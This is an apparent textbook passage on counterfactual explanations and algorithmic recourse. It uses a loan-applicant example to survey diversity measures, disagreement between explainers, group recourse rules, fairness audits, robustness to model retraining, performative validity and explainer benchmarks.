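| $21,700 more income; debt cleared and $1,700 more income | 0.86 | 0.89 | −0.41 |

The last pair is the most diverse, but it requires more of the applicant, so the pair with the lowest loss is waiting or getting a raise.

DiCE minimises the loss by gradient descent from random starting points, so it needs a model with a usable gradient. It can then undo small changes to continuous features, as long as the counterfactual still gets the desired decision.

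Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 people from each of four datasets, asking for up to ten counterfactuals per person. Nearly all the counterfactuals were valid and distinct. Restarting an ordinary search from random points did much worse on data about criminal defendants, where most of its ten counterfactuals were duplicates or invalid. DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original input than those from the ordinary search.

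Diversity alone doesn't make counterfactuals useful. The model predicted an income of at most $50,000 for one person in the census data, a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education. One of DiCE's four counterfactuals for her was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. A developer can learn from this that the model may depend on sex and marital status, but it is worthless as advice. DiCE lets the user fix features or limit their range, which is essential for recourse.

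### What counts as diverse

The determinant is only one measure of diversity, and once counterfactuals are far apart, moving them further apart hardly changes it, because the similarities between them are already nearly zero. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026), DiCE's sets had determinants of 0.976 and 0.979 on two datasets, although the average distance between counterfactuals was 21.7 on one and 38.6 on the other.

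The average distance between pairs has the opposite weakness. Suppose the bank offers our applicant 2.6 more years, 2.7 more years or $21,700 more income. The average distance is 2.35 (using sums again), which seems fairly high even though the first two options are practically the same. The determinant (0.09) and the smallest distance between any two options (0.05) are both low, which reveals the duplication.

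All these measures treat diversity as distance between the altered inputs. Laugel and colleagues distinguish this from diversity in *criteria*, where each counterfactual balances properties such as sparsity and proximity differently, and from diversity in *actions*, where each would require the person to do something different. The choice of definition matters even for the four counterfactuals in the earlier comparison of distances.

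| Kind of diversity | Pair offered to the applicant |
|---|---|
| Criteria (number of changes, Euclidean distance) | 2.6 more years; 1.7 more years with $5,100 more income and $1,400 less debt |
| Feature values (largest distance between the two) | $21,700 more income; debt cleared and $1,700 more income |
| Actions (no feature in common) | 2.6 more years; $21,700 more income |

Someone who cannot wait gets nothing from the criteria pair, and someone whose income is fixed gets nothing from the feature-value pair. Only the actions pair leaves each of them an option. (Waiting and clearing the debt with a small raise would do equally well here.)

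Laugel and colleagues similarly argue that users must be able to see the difference between the options. Users can do this when the options involve different actions, but not when they differ on a criterion such as data density. Distance in feature values meets no need that users have expressed, except perhaps in debugging, yet 24 of the 33 methods in their review rely on it. Some of these methods leave diversity to chance by running a randomised search repeatedly.

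If the model has more than two possible decisions, the counterfactuals can also lead to different decisions, an option that *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) considers. For example, a bank that offers loans at two interest rates could tell our applicant what would have to change to get each rate.

### When explainers disagree

Most decisions have many valid counterfactuals, so different explainers tend to pick different ones. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the counterfactuals that ten explainers produced for one person in an Australian credit dataset, and they vary widely.

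In a much larger experiment, researchers trained a random forest and a neural network on each of 40 datasets, then ran ten counterfactual explainers, including DiCE and four versions of NICE, on 200 decisions by each model. For the average decision, 99.6 percent of the features were absent from at least one explainer's answer, and about 62 percent appeared in at least one. Whoever chooses the explainer can therefore keep almost any feature out of the explanation, and can often include a particular one.

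The 99.6 percent is less striking than it sounds, because NICE's sparsest setting changes only about 15 percent of the features and so leaves out about 85 percent before the other nine explainers are counted. Comparing explainers in pairs gives better evidence of disagreement. NICE's sparsest setting left unchanged 59 percent of the features that DiCE changed for the random forests, and 68 percent for the neural networks.

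The type of model hardly affected the results, but the goal of the explainer did. Together, the six explainers designed to give plausible counterfactuals used nearly 60 percent of the features, while the four designed only to keep changes small used under 40 percent, mostly because plausible counterfactuals change more features at once.

Different counterfactuals can both be true: waiting 2.6 years and earning $21,700 more would each get our applicant the loan. But as with race in the law-school example, a single counterfactual that leaves income and debt unchanged does not show that they played no part. An applicant who hears only about the 2.6 years should therefore ask the bank whether there are other routes, and whether it excluded any features from the search. The bank may also have chosen the counterfactual that suits it best, which *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking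 in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats as a separate problem.

The obvious response is to show several counterfactuals. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* pools counterfactuals from several explainers before taking the Pareto front. The user can look at the whole front if it is small. If it is large, the ideal-point rule selects one counterfactual, but the result no longer depends on a single explainer.

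A set of counterfactuals takes longer to read than a single one and reveals more of the model. Our applicant could work out from the first two routes that a year in the job counts as much as about $8,300 of income, and from the third that repaying $1 of debt counts as much as about $1.67 of income. An applicant who knows that the score is linear can then work out the whole rule except its scale. I don't think this is a drawback for the applicant, but it is for a bank that wants to keep its model secret.

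### Rules and directions for groups

A regulator, or a bank checking a model before use, needs to know what thousands of people would have to change to get a different decision. Reading their counterfactuals one by one is impractical. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, summarise them as rules with two levels. The outer level names a subgroup, such as people under 30, and the inner level gives its recourse, such as "if time in the job is under two years, make it four years".

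Their method, AReS, first collects combinations of feature values that are common in the data and builds candidate rules from them. It then looks for a small set of rules that covers many people, gives advice that fails for few of them, uses features that are easy to change, and keeps the changes small. The user limits the number of rules (20 in the experiments), their length and the number of subgroups. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so AReS uses a local search with a guarantee on how far its result can fall short of the best.

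To learn which features are easy to change, AReS asks experts to compare them two at a time. If β is the cost of changing a feature, the model assumes that experts call feature i harder than feature j with probability

e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ).

If three quarters of the comparisons put income above time in the job, income's cost is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. Rawal and Lakkaraju simulated these comparisons instead of asking anyone, so their experiments don't show what real experts would say.

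A rule that asks everyone for the same change is bound to fit some people badly. Four years in the job would be enough for our applicant, but not for someone with the same debt and an income of $30,000. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, therefore share only the direction of change and let its size vary:

x′ = x + kδ,

where δ is the same for the whole group and k is the smallest multiple that works for the individual.

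Suppose our applicant, 1.3 points short, is in a group with two others who are 0.5 and 0.1 points short. Telling all three to wait 2.6 years would work, but the other two would wait far longer than they need to. Telling them all to wait one year would not be enough for our applicant. If they share only the direction of the change and each goes as far as necessary, they wait 2.6 years, 1 year and 0.2 years, or under 1.3 years on average. GLOBE-CE looks for a good direction by sampling many changes of equal size and keeping the one that reverses the most decisions. It then scales that change for each person.

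For categorical features, GLOBE-CE encodes each category as a 0 or 1, adds kδ, and picks the category with the largest resulting value. Ley and colleagues prove that the result is always a list of if-then rules in which every rule for a given feature leads to the same category, and that raising k only adds rules to the list. On German credit data, a rule moving people from one account status to another reversed 33.5 percent of the refusals. Four more rules, covering account status, telephone and employment, raised this to 93.9 percent.

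A single direction of change may still be too crude for a varied population. Furman and colleagues include two methods that work on subgroups, GLANCE and T-CREx. GLANCE groups people who are similar both in their features and in the changes that work for them, and looks for a few actions that together serve most of them. T-CREx fits decision trees that imitate the model and extracts rules from them, along with "metarules" that give the region of inputs where each rule is the best option.

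### Comparing the cost of recourse between groups

These summaries can show whether people in one group must do more than people in another to change the model's decision. The usual test finds the easiest recourse for each person refused and compares the average effort required in each group.

The group that is refused more often can be the one that needs smaller changes to be accepted. Ley and colleagues built a decision tree that was biased against women in its decisions, but the men it refused generally needed larger changes. Nine tenths of the refused women needed only healthcare, at a cost of 1, while nine tenths of the refused men needed a job and property, at a cost of 2. The job and property would have cost a woman 3, so anyone reading the rules without knowing how many people each applied to would probably conclude that women needed the larger changes.

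That is roughly what happened when they showed explanations of this model to machine-learning practitioners. Seven of the eight who saw AReS rules reported a bias in recourse, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's output, which includes the share of people each rule reaches, described the bias correctly. On a second model, four of eight described the bias correctly with GLOBE-CE and none with AReS.

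AReS did better in Rawal and Lakkaraju's own study, where the model required one racial group to change twice as many features. Nine of the ten participants who saw the rules noticed the bias, compared with two of the ten who saw averages of individual recourse. With a logistic regression, though, both kinds of explanation revealed equally well that a bias existed. The groups in all these studies were very small, and Rawal and Lakkaraju deliberately introduced a racial bias into each of their models.

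An audit also needs costs that are close to the true minimum. If a search finds the lowest-cost recourse for one group but overshoots for the other, the audit will show a bias that doesn't exist or hide a real one. Missing part of a group distorts the comparison in a similar way. Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that this is most likely for groups with little data, and recommend treating a difference as a reason to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

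Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that unfairness can remain even when distances to the decision boundary are exact and equal across groups, because distance doesn't account for the effects of a person's actions. Suppose each extra year in the job raises pay by $2,000 in group A but by nothing in group B. Two applicants, one from each group, have the same profile as our applicant. The model treats them identically, and the ordinary counterfactual for both is 2.6 more years in the job. But the applicant from group A needs only 2.1 more years, because their pay will rise during that time.

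Comparing people with the same present profile may understate the difference, because group membership has already affected that profile. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore also compare a person with the same person as they would have been in the other group. If the applicant from group B had belonged to group A, the year already worked would have brought $2,000 more income. The score would have been −1.18 instead of −1.3, and the remaining wait about 1.9 years instead of 2.6.

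The difference comes entirely from the employers, not from the bank's formula, which doesn't mention group membership. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore ask whether it is better to change the classifier or the conditions behind the data. The bank could give group B a lower cut-off, but equal raises would remove the cause. Deciding between them requires knowing how pay depends on group and time in the job, and, as discussed earlier, the true causal equations are hard to find.

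## Checking that the counterfactual survives small changes and retraining

Suppose our applicant takes the advice to stay in the job for 2.6 more years. Meanwhile the bank retrains its model on newer loans, and the weight on each year in the job falls from 0.5 to 0.4. When the applicant returns, the score is 2.4 + 1.44 − 1.2 − 3 = −0.36, and the bank refuses again.

To be safe for any weight between 0.4 and 0.5, the applicant would have to wait 3.5 years or earn just over $23,300 more. The wait grows by more than a third but the raise by only 8 percent, because the lower weight takes 0.36 points off the score of someone with 3.6 years in the job and only 0.1 off the score of someone with one year. If the weight could fall to 0.3, the applicant would have to wait 5 years or earn $25,000 more, and both changes would be 2.5 MADs away. If it could fall below 0.3, the raise would be nearer. Allowing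 for retraining can therefore change both the action an explainer should recommend and its size.

### Four kinds of robustness

As described earlier, *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* distinguishes four changes, including retraining. The table also shows how researchers usually measure robustness to each.

| What changes | What should stay the same | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
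| The model, through retraining | Validity of x′ | Share of counterfactuals still valid under the new model |
| The choice among equally good models | Validity of x′ | Share still valid under the alternatives |
| How exactly the person carries out the advice | Validity of x′ | Share of slightly altered copies of x′ that lose the wanted decision |
| The input x | x′ itself | Expected distance between the counterfactuals for similar inputs |

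A counterfactual can be robust to one of these changes and not to another. If our applicant moves to a new employer for a $30,000 raise, they have no time in the job, so their score is exactly 0 whatever weight the model gives to years. This counterfactual survives the retraining but not a small change, since a raise of $29,900 would not be enough. Waiting 2.7 years survives a small change but not the retraining. The applicant could return a month early and still get the loan from the original model, but not from the retrained one.

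Equally good models are a problem even if the data never changes. Vidal and Ferry describe the *Rashomon effect*, where many models often predict about equally well while relying on different features. Suppose the bank has five such models and goes by majority vote, and three of them reject our applicant. A counterfactual can reverse the vote by changing the decision of just one of those three. The other two would still reject the applicant, so the approval would depend on a single model. An explainer can instead join several neural networks into one and search for an input that all of them approve, but the survey notes that finding such an input is NP-complete.

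Instability under input changes can also hide discrimination. The survey describes an experiment in which researchers trained neural networks so that people outside a protected group could always get easier recourse than people inside it. Gradient-based explainers were vulnerable to this manipulation. Possible defences include starting the search from random points, using fewer features and making the model smaller.

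### How researchers found the problem

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, were the first to test systematically whether advice survives a change in the data. They trained a model, generated counterfactuals for the people it refused, and then trained the same type of model with the same settings on a second dataset. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that the second model refused, for Wachter and colleagues' method on two pairs of datasets.

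| Model | Bail records, 1978 then 1980 | German credit, before and after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 3.9% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 36.8% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 23.7% |
| Larger neural network | 0.1% | 0% |

The larger neural network was the safest model on both pairs, but 91 percent of the counterfactuals for the bail records failed on a smaller network. Almost none of the counterfactuals from the first logistic regression for bail worked on the second, even though the two models were 94 and 95 percent accurate. A third pair of datasets, from schools in Jordan and Kuwait, had only about 125 records each, but at least 30 percent of the counterfactuals failed in every case where the explainer found any. On the credit data, 96 percent of the profiles that causal recourse recommended also failed on the corrected random forest.

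Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that cheaper recourse is more likely to fail. If a linear boundary moves by δ without tilting, and the distances of the counterfactuals beyond the old boundary follow an exponential distribution with rate ρ, the share that fails is

1 − e^(−ρδ).

If the counterfactuals are on average 0.1 beyond the boundary (ρ = 10) and the boundary moves 0.1 towards them, 63 percent of them fail. An exact optimiser does worse because it puts every counterfactual on the boundary, where any move in that direction invalidates it. A move in the other direction invalidates none of them, and in simulations some shifts in the data also invalidated none.

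Even a tiny change to the training data can invalidate counterfactuals. Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, retrained boosted trees on the German credit data after removing a single record. Of the counterfactuals from FOCUS, the gradient method for tree ensembles, 73 percent remained valid, compared with 84 percent of those from FACE and 92.5 percent of nearest unlike neighbours.

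### Preparing for the worst case

The first remedy was to look for a counterfactual that the least favourable new model would still approve. ROAR, from Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, solves

min over x′ of [ max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(M_δ(x′), approve) + λ c(x, x′) ].

M_δ is the model with its parameters shifted by δ, and Δ is the set of shifts to guard against, such as all those that move each weight by at most 0.1. The loss ℓ penalises missing approval, and c is the cost of the change. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

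1. Find the shift in Δ that most harms the current x′.
2. Move x′ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss under that shifted model, and return to step 1.

If only the weight on years can change, by at most 0.1, the worst case for our applicant is always a weight of 0.4. The original model would approve the applicant at 3.6 years, but the search keeps adding years and ends near 4.5 if it puts enough emphasis on approval.

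ROAR works directly on linear models. For other models, it first uses LIME to fit a linear approximation near x, then uses that approximation to search for a counterfactual. Upadhyay and colleagues compared ROAR with Wachter and colleagues' method on three shifts in real data. These results are for logistic regression, with L1 distance measuring how far the counterfactual is from x.

| Shift | Still valid: Wachter | Still valid: ROAR | Cost: Wachter | Cost: ROAR |
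|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, corrected records | 54% | 94% | 1.02 | 3.13 |
| Small-business loans, different years | 31% | 98% | 3.57 | 3.14 |
| Portuguese pupils, different school | 29% | 67% | 8.37 | 10.88 |

On the credit data, making recourse robust tripled its cost. On the business loans, ROAR's recourse was more robust and had a lower cost than that of Wachter and colleagues' method, which is possible only because their method had made larger changes than necessary. Ustun and colleagues' integer program found recourse for the business loans at a cost of 1.50, but only 16 percent of it survived.

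ROAR's alternating steps may also miss the best solution. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) therefore looks for the optimal recourse within the same worst-case framework.

### Testing the neighbourhood

Bounding the change in a model's parameters makes little sense for tree ensembles, because retraining can rearrange the trees completely while hardly changing their decisions. Dutta and colleagues instead look at how the current model treats inputs near the counterfactual. Their method, RobX, draws random points around x′, runs the model on them and computes

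R(x′) = mean approval probability − standard deviation.

Suppose the model gives half of the points near one counterfactual a probability of 1.0 and the other half 0.4. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so R = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If every point near a second counterfactual gets 0.65, the standard deviation is 0 and R = 0.65. The second has a lower mean but is the safer choice, because the first is close to a region where the model predicts the unwanted outcome.

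RobX can start from any explainer's counterfactual:

1. If R(x′) reaches a threshold τ, return x′.
2. Otherwise, find several nearby records that the model approves and that pass the same test.
3. Move x′ towards each of these records in steps until it passes, and return whichever result is closest to x.

Dutta and colleagues prove that the probability of a new model refusing a record that passes the test is at most

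V² / (V² + (τ − 0.5)²),

where V limits how much the predictions of retrained models vary for that record. With V = 0.1 and τ = 0.8, the limit is 10 percent. The proof assumes that the average prediction of the retrained models is higher than R, which nobody can check without retraining. It also applies only to real records, whereas RobX usually returns a point somewhere on the way to one.

Dutta and colleagues tested RobX by training boosted trees on half of the HELOC data and retraining them on the other half. Only 29.5 percent of FOCUS's counterfactuals stayed valid after retraining, but all of them did once RobX had adjusted them. The adjustment raised the average L1 distance from 0.21 to 1.52. Dutta and colleagues call such increases slight, but a sevenfold increase would probably matter to an applicant who has to make the changes.

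Requiring a higher approval probability is a much simpler precaution, and it also did well. When FOCUS had to reach a probability of 70 percent instead of 50, 92 percent of its counterfactuals survived, at a distance of only 0.59. But they were less realistic, and with a higher threshold the search takes longer and sometimes finds nothing.

### Certificates and probabilities

An *interval certificate* proves that every model within a given range would approve the counterfactual. Suppose the weight on income can end up between 0.058 and 0.062 and the weight on years between 0.4 and 0.6. With 4.5 years in the job, our applicant's score then lies between −0.08 and 0.98. The lower end is negative, so at least one model in the range would refuse the application, and the counterfactual can't be certified. With 4.7 years the lower end is 0, so every model in the range would approve it.

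In *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), Jiang, Leofante and colleagues extend this to neural networks. They replace each weight with an interval and use mixed-integer programming to bound the output. The bounds can be wider than the true range, so the test may reject a safe counterfactual, but it never certifies an unsafe one. Their method RNCE returns a nearby record that passes the test. They also give a procedure that can be added to other explainers. It raises the required approval score until the resulting counterfactual passes.

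APΔS, from *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024), uses sampling instead of a proof. It randomly shifts the network's weights within a chosen radius and checks whether the shifted networks classify x′ as approved. If fewer than 99.5 percent of all such networks would do so, the chance that 1,378 randomly chosen ones all do is about 0.1 percent. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence that x′ survives nearly all weight changes within the radius, but the test doesn't cover larger changes.

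A bank that changes to a different type of model has no matching weights to compare. For such cases, Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, developed BetaRCE. The bank first decides which changes to prepare for, such as new data, other settings or a different architecture. It trains a sample of models with those changes and counts how many approve x′. BetaRCE treats the unknown share of approving models as a quantity with a beta distribution. If a of k sampled models approve, the distribution is

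Beta(a + 0.5, k − a + 0.5),

and the counterfactual passes if this share is at least δ with probability α. With 32 models, δ = 0.9 and α = 0.95, all 32 must approve. If one refuses, the lower limit on the share drops from 0.94 to 0.88. When a counterfactual fails, BetaRCE searches around it for a nearby one that passes. The bank can reuse the same 32 models for every applicant.

Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, also train a set of alternative models, but use them to label each record with its average approval probability across the models. A normalizing flow then learns the distribution of records at each level of this average, so an explainer can search for a plausible input at, say, 0.7 or above without running the models again. However, an average of 0.7 is ambiguous, because it could mean that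 all 40 models give a probability near 0.7, or that 28 give a probability near 1 and 12 give a probability near 0.

### Testing every method on the same changes

These methods guard against different changes, and their inventors mostly tested each one against the changes it was designed for. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, therefore gave them all the same test. They trained five small neural networks on each of four datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and HELOC). They then altered each network in eight ways, making 25 versions for each way, or 200 in all. Each method produced one counterfactual per case without access to these versions, and the researchers ran that counterfactual through all 200.

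| Kind of change | How the researchers made it | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Retrain on records drawn at random with replacement | 4.92% |
| Architecture | Change the network's width and depth | 4.69% |
| New initialization | Retrain from different random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Label update | Flip 1 to 10 percent of the training labels | 3.69% |
| Training configuration | Change the optimiser and its settings | 3.10% |
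| Data addition | Add 25 to 100 percent of a reserved pool of records | 2.18% |
| Data deletion | Remove 1 to 10 percent of the records | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter change | Shift the weights at random by a small amount | 0.95% |

RNCE and APΔS offer guarantees about the mildest change. Ordinary retraining on a bootstrap sample altered about five times as many predictions as that change did.

All of the eight methods except Wachter and colleagues' method and the nearest unlike neighbour aim at robustness. One of these six, RBR, guards against shifts in the distribution of the data instead of in the model's parameters. The table gives the share of requests for which a method found a valid counterfactual that remained valid, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average MAD-weighted change per feature. RobX appears twice, once with a moderate threshold and once with a strict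 one.

| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | HELOC | Distance on HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 0.44 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 94.8% | 85.9% | 82.0% | 83.1% | 0.86 |
| RBR | 77.1% | 81.7% | 75.7% | 65.2% | 0.49 |
| ROAR with LIME | 94.6% | 90.8% | 67.8% | 86.2% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | 53.1% | 83.5% | 95.5% | 93.8% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% | 99.3% | 97.1% | 97.7% | 0.92 |
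| RNCE | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, moderate | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.37 |

RobX was the most reliable method. At least 99.4 percent of its valid counterfactuals survived for every dataset and kind of change, although it never uses a retrained model. Its strict threshold barely improved survival but required much larger changes to the input, so the moderate one is the better choice here. BetaRCE was nearly as robust and required smaller input changes than moderate RobX on every dataset. The difference was clearest on wine, where BetaRCE's average distance was 0.53 and moderate RobX's was 0.80.

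APΔS varied the most. On the breast cancer data, 94 percent of its valid counterfactuals survived bounded parameter changes, but only 16 percent survived a change of architecture and 11 percent a new initialization. Its guarantee doesn't cover changes of architecture or initialization. The radius probably explains much of the difference between datasets. Kostrzewa and Zięba set it by measuring how far the weights moved in a brief update on reserved data. The radius was less than 0.01 for breast cancer and diabetes, which had few reserved records, and 0.03 to 0.05 for wine and HELOC, where APΔS did much better.

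A larger radius does not always work, however. When the researchers measured the radius on independently trained networks, it rose to between 0.6 and 1, and APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the people they tried. Two networks can make nearly the same decisions with very different weights, so a radius large enough to include both also includes many useless networks.

RNCE did well on every kind of change, although its certificate covers only tiny shifts in the weights. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this result to the way they retrained the networks, and warn that other ways of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals. Returning real records probably also helps RNCE, since even the plain nearest neighbour stayed valid far more often than the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method.

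The usual robustness score counts only counterfactuals that were valid to begin with, which can be very misleading. On the wine data, ROAR scores 93.1 percent and the nearest neighbour 82.0 percent. But ROAR searched on LIME's linear approximation, and only 72.8 percent of its counterfactuals were valid on the actual network. Out of 1,000 cases, ROAR would therefore produce 678 counterfactuals that were valid and survived, compared with 820 for the nearest neighbour. Coverage matters too, because the score also leaves out cases where a method returns nothing, such as the nearly 10 percent of breast cancer cases on which APΔS ran out of time.

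The benchmark is the best comparison so far, but it covers only small neural networks with numerical features, and it did not test whether people could carry out the suggested changes. All the altered models were trained on data from the same source as the originals, not from a later year or another country, the kinds of shift that did the most damage in Rawal and colleagues' study.

### Keeping the promise instead

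Robust advice requires larger changes from every applicant to protect those whom a new model would otherwise refuse. If the weight on years stays at 0.5, an applicant who waited 3.5 years has waited almost a year longer than necessary. The bank could instead take on the risk of a model change by recording its advice and approving anyone who follows it.

Dutta and colleagues object that the records would take a lot of storage, and that two nearly identical applicants could get different decisions because only one of them had received advice. The first objection seems weak, since a bank already keeps far more data on each applicant. The second is more serious, although the applicants do differ in that one of them acted on the bank's advice.

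Neither approach makes sense after a drastic change. If a recession makes the old criteria useless for predicting repayment, the advice ought to change too. No method could guarantee that its advice would stay valid in such a case. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble and dataset, there is another ensemble that invalidates all the counterfactuals.

### When the advice changes the model

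The advice itself can also change the model. Suppose time in the job predicts repayment only because reliable people tend to keep their jobs. If the bank tells thousands of refused applicants to stay in their jobs, many will return with longer records but be no more reliable. When the bank retrains the model, time in the job predicts repayment less well, so its weight in the model falls and the advice no longer works.

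König and colleagues call recourse *performatively valid* if this cannot happen. Let b be the original model and bᵐ the best possible model after retraining on a mixture of original applicants and refused people who have followed their advice. A recourse method is performatively valid for a group of people if, for each of their profiles x and every proportion in the mixture,

b(x) = approve implies bᵐ(x) = approve.

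Performative validity is guaranteed if the action A that someone took gives no information about whether they are now qualified (Lᵖ) beyond what their new features Xᵖ already show:

A ⫫ Lᵖ | Xᵖ.

The main theorem identifies what can break this condition. It distinguishes *causes* of being qualified from *effects* of it. In König and colleagues' example, a company uses a model to choose whom to interview for a software engineering job. A master's degree is a cause, because studying teaches people to program. Activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, is an effect, because good programmers tend to be active there. If no hidden factor influences several of the variables, performative invalidity has only two possible sources:

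1. The recommended action changes an effect.
2. The model's decision or the choice of action depends on an effect.

As an example of the first source, suppose the company advises people to be more active on GitHub, and they install a tool that posts trivial changes every day. Activity then no longer indicates skill, so the retrained model gives it no weight, and the people who followed the advice don't get interviews.

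The second is less obvious, because it can invalidate even the advice to get a degree. Suppose half of the applicants have a degree, and each applicant has a level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, that the company cannot observe. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but only qualified applicants are active among those without one. The model accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, so it accepts people with a degree, 55 percent of whom are qualified, and refuses people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

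Everyone in the refused group has an autonomy of at most 0.55. If they all get degrees, only the 18 percent (0.10 / 0.55) with an autonomy above 0.45 become qualified, but in the data they all look the same as everyone else with a degree. If they make up a fifth of the new data, the share of qualified people among those with a degree falls from 55 to 43 percent, and the retrained model refuses everyone with a degree, including people who had one from the start.

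König and colleagues prove that acting only on causes is enough in two situations. In one, the hidden influences take new random values before the second decision, as when a score depends partly on someone's mood that day. In the other, a person's features carry the same information about the hidden influences before and after the action, which holds for many simple models, including linear ones with added noise. Outside these situations, a guarantee may require removing effects from the model, which can make it much less accurate.

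The experiments compared ordinary counterfactuals, causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse (which aims to make people qualified instead of merely accepted) in five simulated settings and one based on real college admissions data. Each setting had one cause and one effect. A third of the data for retraining came from people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate of people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals or causal recourse fell by nearly 80 percent after retraining. The rate for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse did not fall in any of the six settings, including those that the proofs don't cover.

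The researchers deliberately made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the first two methods always recommended changing the effect. The experiments therefore show how badly such advice can fail, but not how often people receive it in practice. The damage also depends on how many people follow the advice. One applicant who games a model hardly affects the next version, but a bank that sends the same suggestion to everyone it refuses may well affect it.

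## Comparing explainers on benchmarks

Kostrzewa and Zięba could rank methods for robustness because they ran them all on the same altered models. Such comparisons are rarer for other properties. Stępka, Lango and Stefanowski point out in *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) that most papers introducing an explainer do not test it against earlier ones on benchmark data.

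### What a fair comparison needs

A counterfactual depends on the model as much as on the explainer. A fair comparison therefore gives every explainer the same trained model, the same split between training and test records, the same people whose predictions it must explain, and the same constraints. If one explainer may change all three of our applicant's features, it can recommend 2.6 more years in the job, at a distance of 1.3 MADs. If another may change only income, the best it can recommend is the $21,700 raise, at 2.17 MADs. This difference comes from the constraints, so we can't use it to judge which search is better.

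A benchmark must also count the cases where an explainer finds no counterfactual. Suppose three applicants are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.3 points short of approval, and two explainers advise them all to wait. Explainer A always finds the shortest wait. Explainer B asks for 50 percent more than necessary and finds nothing for the third applicant. If the benchmark averages only the successful cases, B scores better than A, with an average change of 0.45 points against 0.63.

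| Applicant's shortfall | Distance with A | Distance with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 points | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1.3 points | 1.30 | none found |
| Average over successes | 0.63 | 0.45 |

B has the lower average, although it does worse for all three applicants. Comparing only the two applicants for whom both explainers found a counterfactual corrects the ranking, with averages of 0.30 for A and 0.45 for B. With a dozen explainers, however, there may be few such applicants, and most of them will be easy cases. Distances therefore mean little without the share of all requests that ended in a valid counterfactual.

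### Early benchmarks

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021) released CARLA, a software library with 11 explainers, and tested the explainers on three datasets, each with a logistic regression and a small neural network. They left out causal methods because these usually require the true causal graph. The table gives their results for five explainers on the neural network for census data, where age, sex and race had to stay fixed. AR-LIME is Ustun and colleagues' integer program applied to LIME's linear approximation of the network.

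| Explainer | Nearby records with the wanted decision | Unnecessary changes | Fixed features changed | Success | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 62% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 28% | 1.59 |
| CEM | 26% | 3.96 | 0.66 | 100% | 1.10 |
| DiCE | 71% | 0.53 | 0.17 | 100% | 0.13 |
| Growing spheres | 30% | 3.77 | 0.09 | 100% | 0.01 |
| Wachter | 23% | 4.45 | 0.83 | 50% | 15.72 |

AR-LIME, a real example of explainer B, was among the sparsest explainers and made no unnecessary changes, but it worked for only 28 percent of people here and 7 percent on the Give Me Some Credit data.

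A change counts as unnecessary if the new decision stays when that feature alone is set back to its original value. This can overstate how many changes could be dropped. Either waiting 2.6 years or earning $21,700 more would be enough for our applicant, so if an explainer's output included both, both would count as unnecessary, even though the applicant can't drop both.

On the Give Me Some Credit data, only age had to stay fixed. FACE, REVISE and CLUE (another explainer that searches a latent space) still changed it in at least 90 percent of their counterfactuals for the neural network. FACE can forbid such changes, so the benchmark apparently ran it without that rule.

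A survey published in 2022 compared explainers on four datasets, with a random forest and a neural network for each dataset and 100 test records per model. Some explainers often returned no counterfactual. For one refused applicant in the German credit data, Wachter and colleagues' method, CEM and CEGP all failed to find one, even with different settings. No explainer did well on every property. Wachter and colleagues' method and CEGP stayed closest to the original input, CEM and a brute-force search changed the fewest features, and DiCE and a case-based explainer gave the most varied sets of counterfactuals.

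Endogenous explainers, which reuse values from real records, had the best trade-offs, and the survey recommends trying them first. Part of their advantage comes from measuring plausibility as the distance to the nearest record, because an explainer that returns a complete record from the reference data gets a perfect score by definition. But the survey also found that explainers that don't rely on optimisation were faster and more reliably produced valid and actionable counterfactuals, which the plausibility measure cannot explain.

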